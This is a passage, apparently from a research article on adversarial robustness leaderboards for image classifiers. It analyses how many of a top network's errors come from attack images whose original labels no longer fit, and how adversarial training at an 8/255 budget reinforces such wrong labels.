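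Most of the improvement still possible on the leaderboard is meaningful. The record network misclassifies 1,902 images that people can recognise, and fixing only those errors would raise its score to about 93%. Its other 727 errors are on images whose original label no longer fits. If future gains were spread evenly over all the errors, these images would account for 28% of each new point. Removing them from the benchmark would not permanently solve the problem, because each attack is tailored to its target and the exact images would differ for another network.

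In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks at 8/255 during training also produce some images that no longer fit their labels. Adversarial training then trains the network to assign those labels anyway. A smaller budget would avoid some of these wrong labels, and Kireev and colleagues' results suggest it would also improve accuracy on corrupted images, but the network would score lower on the current leaderboard.
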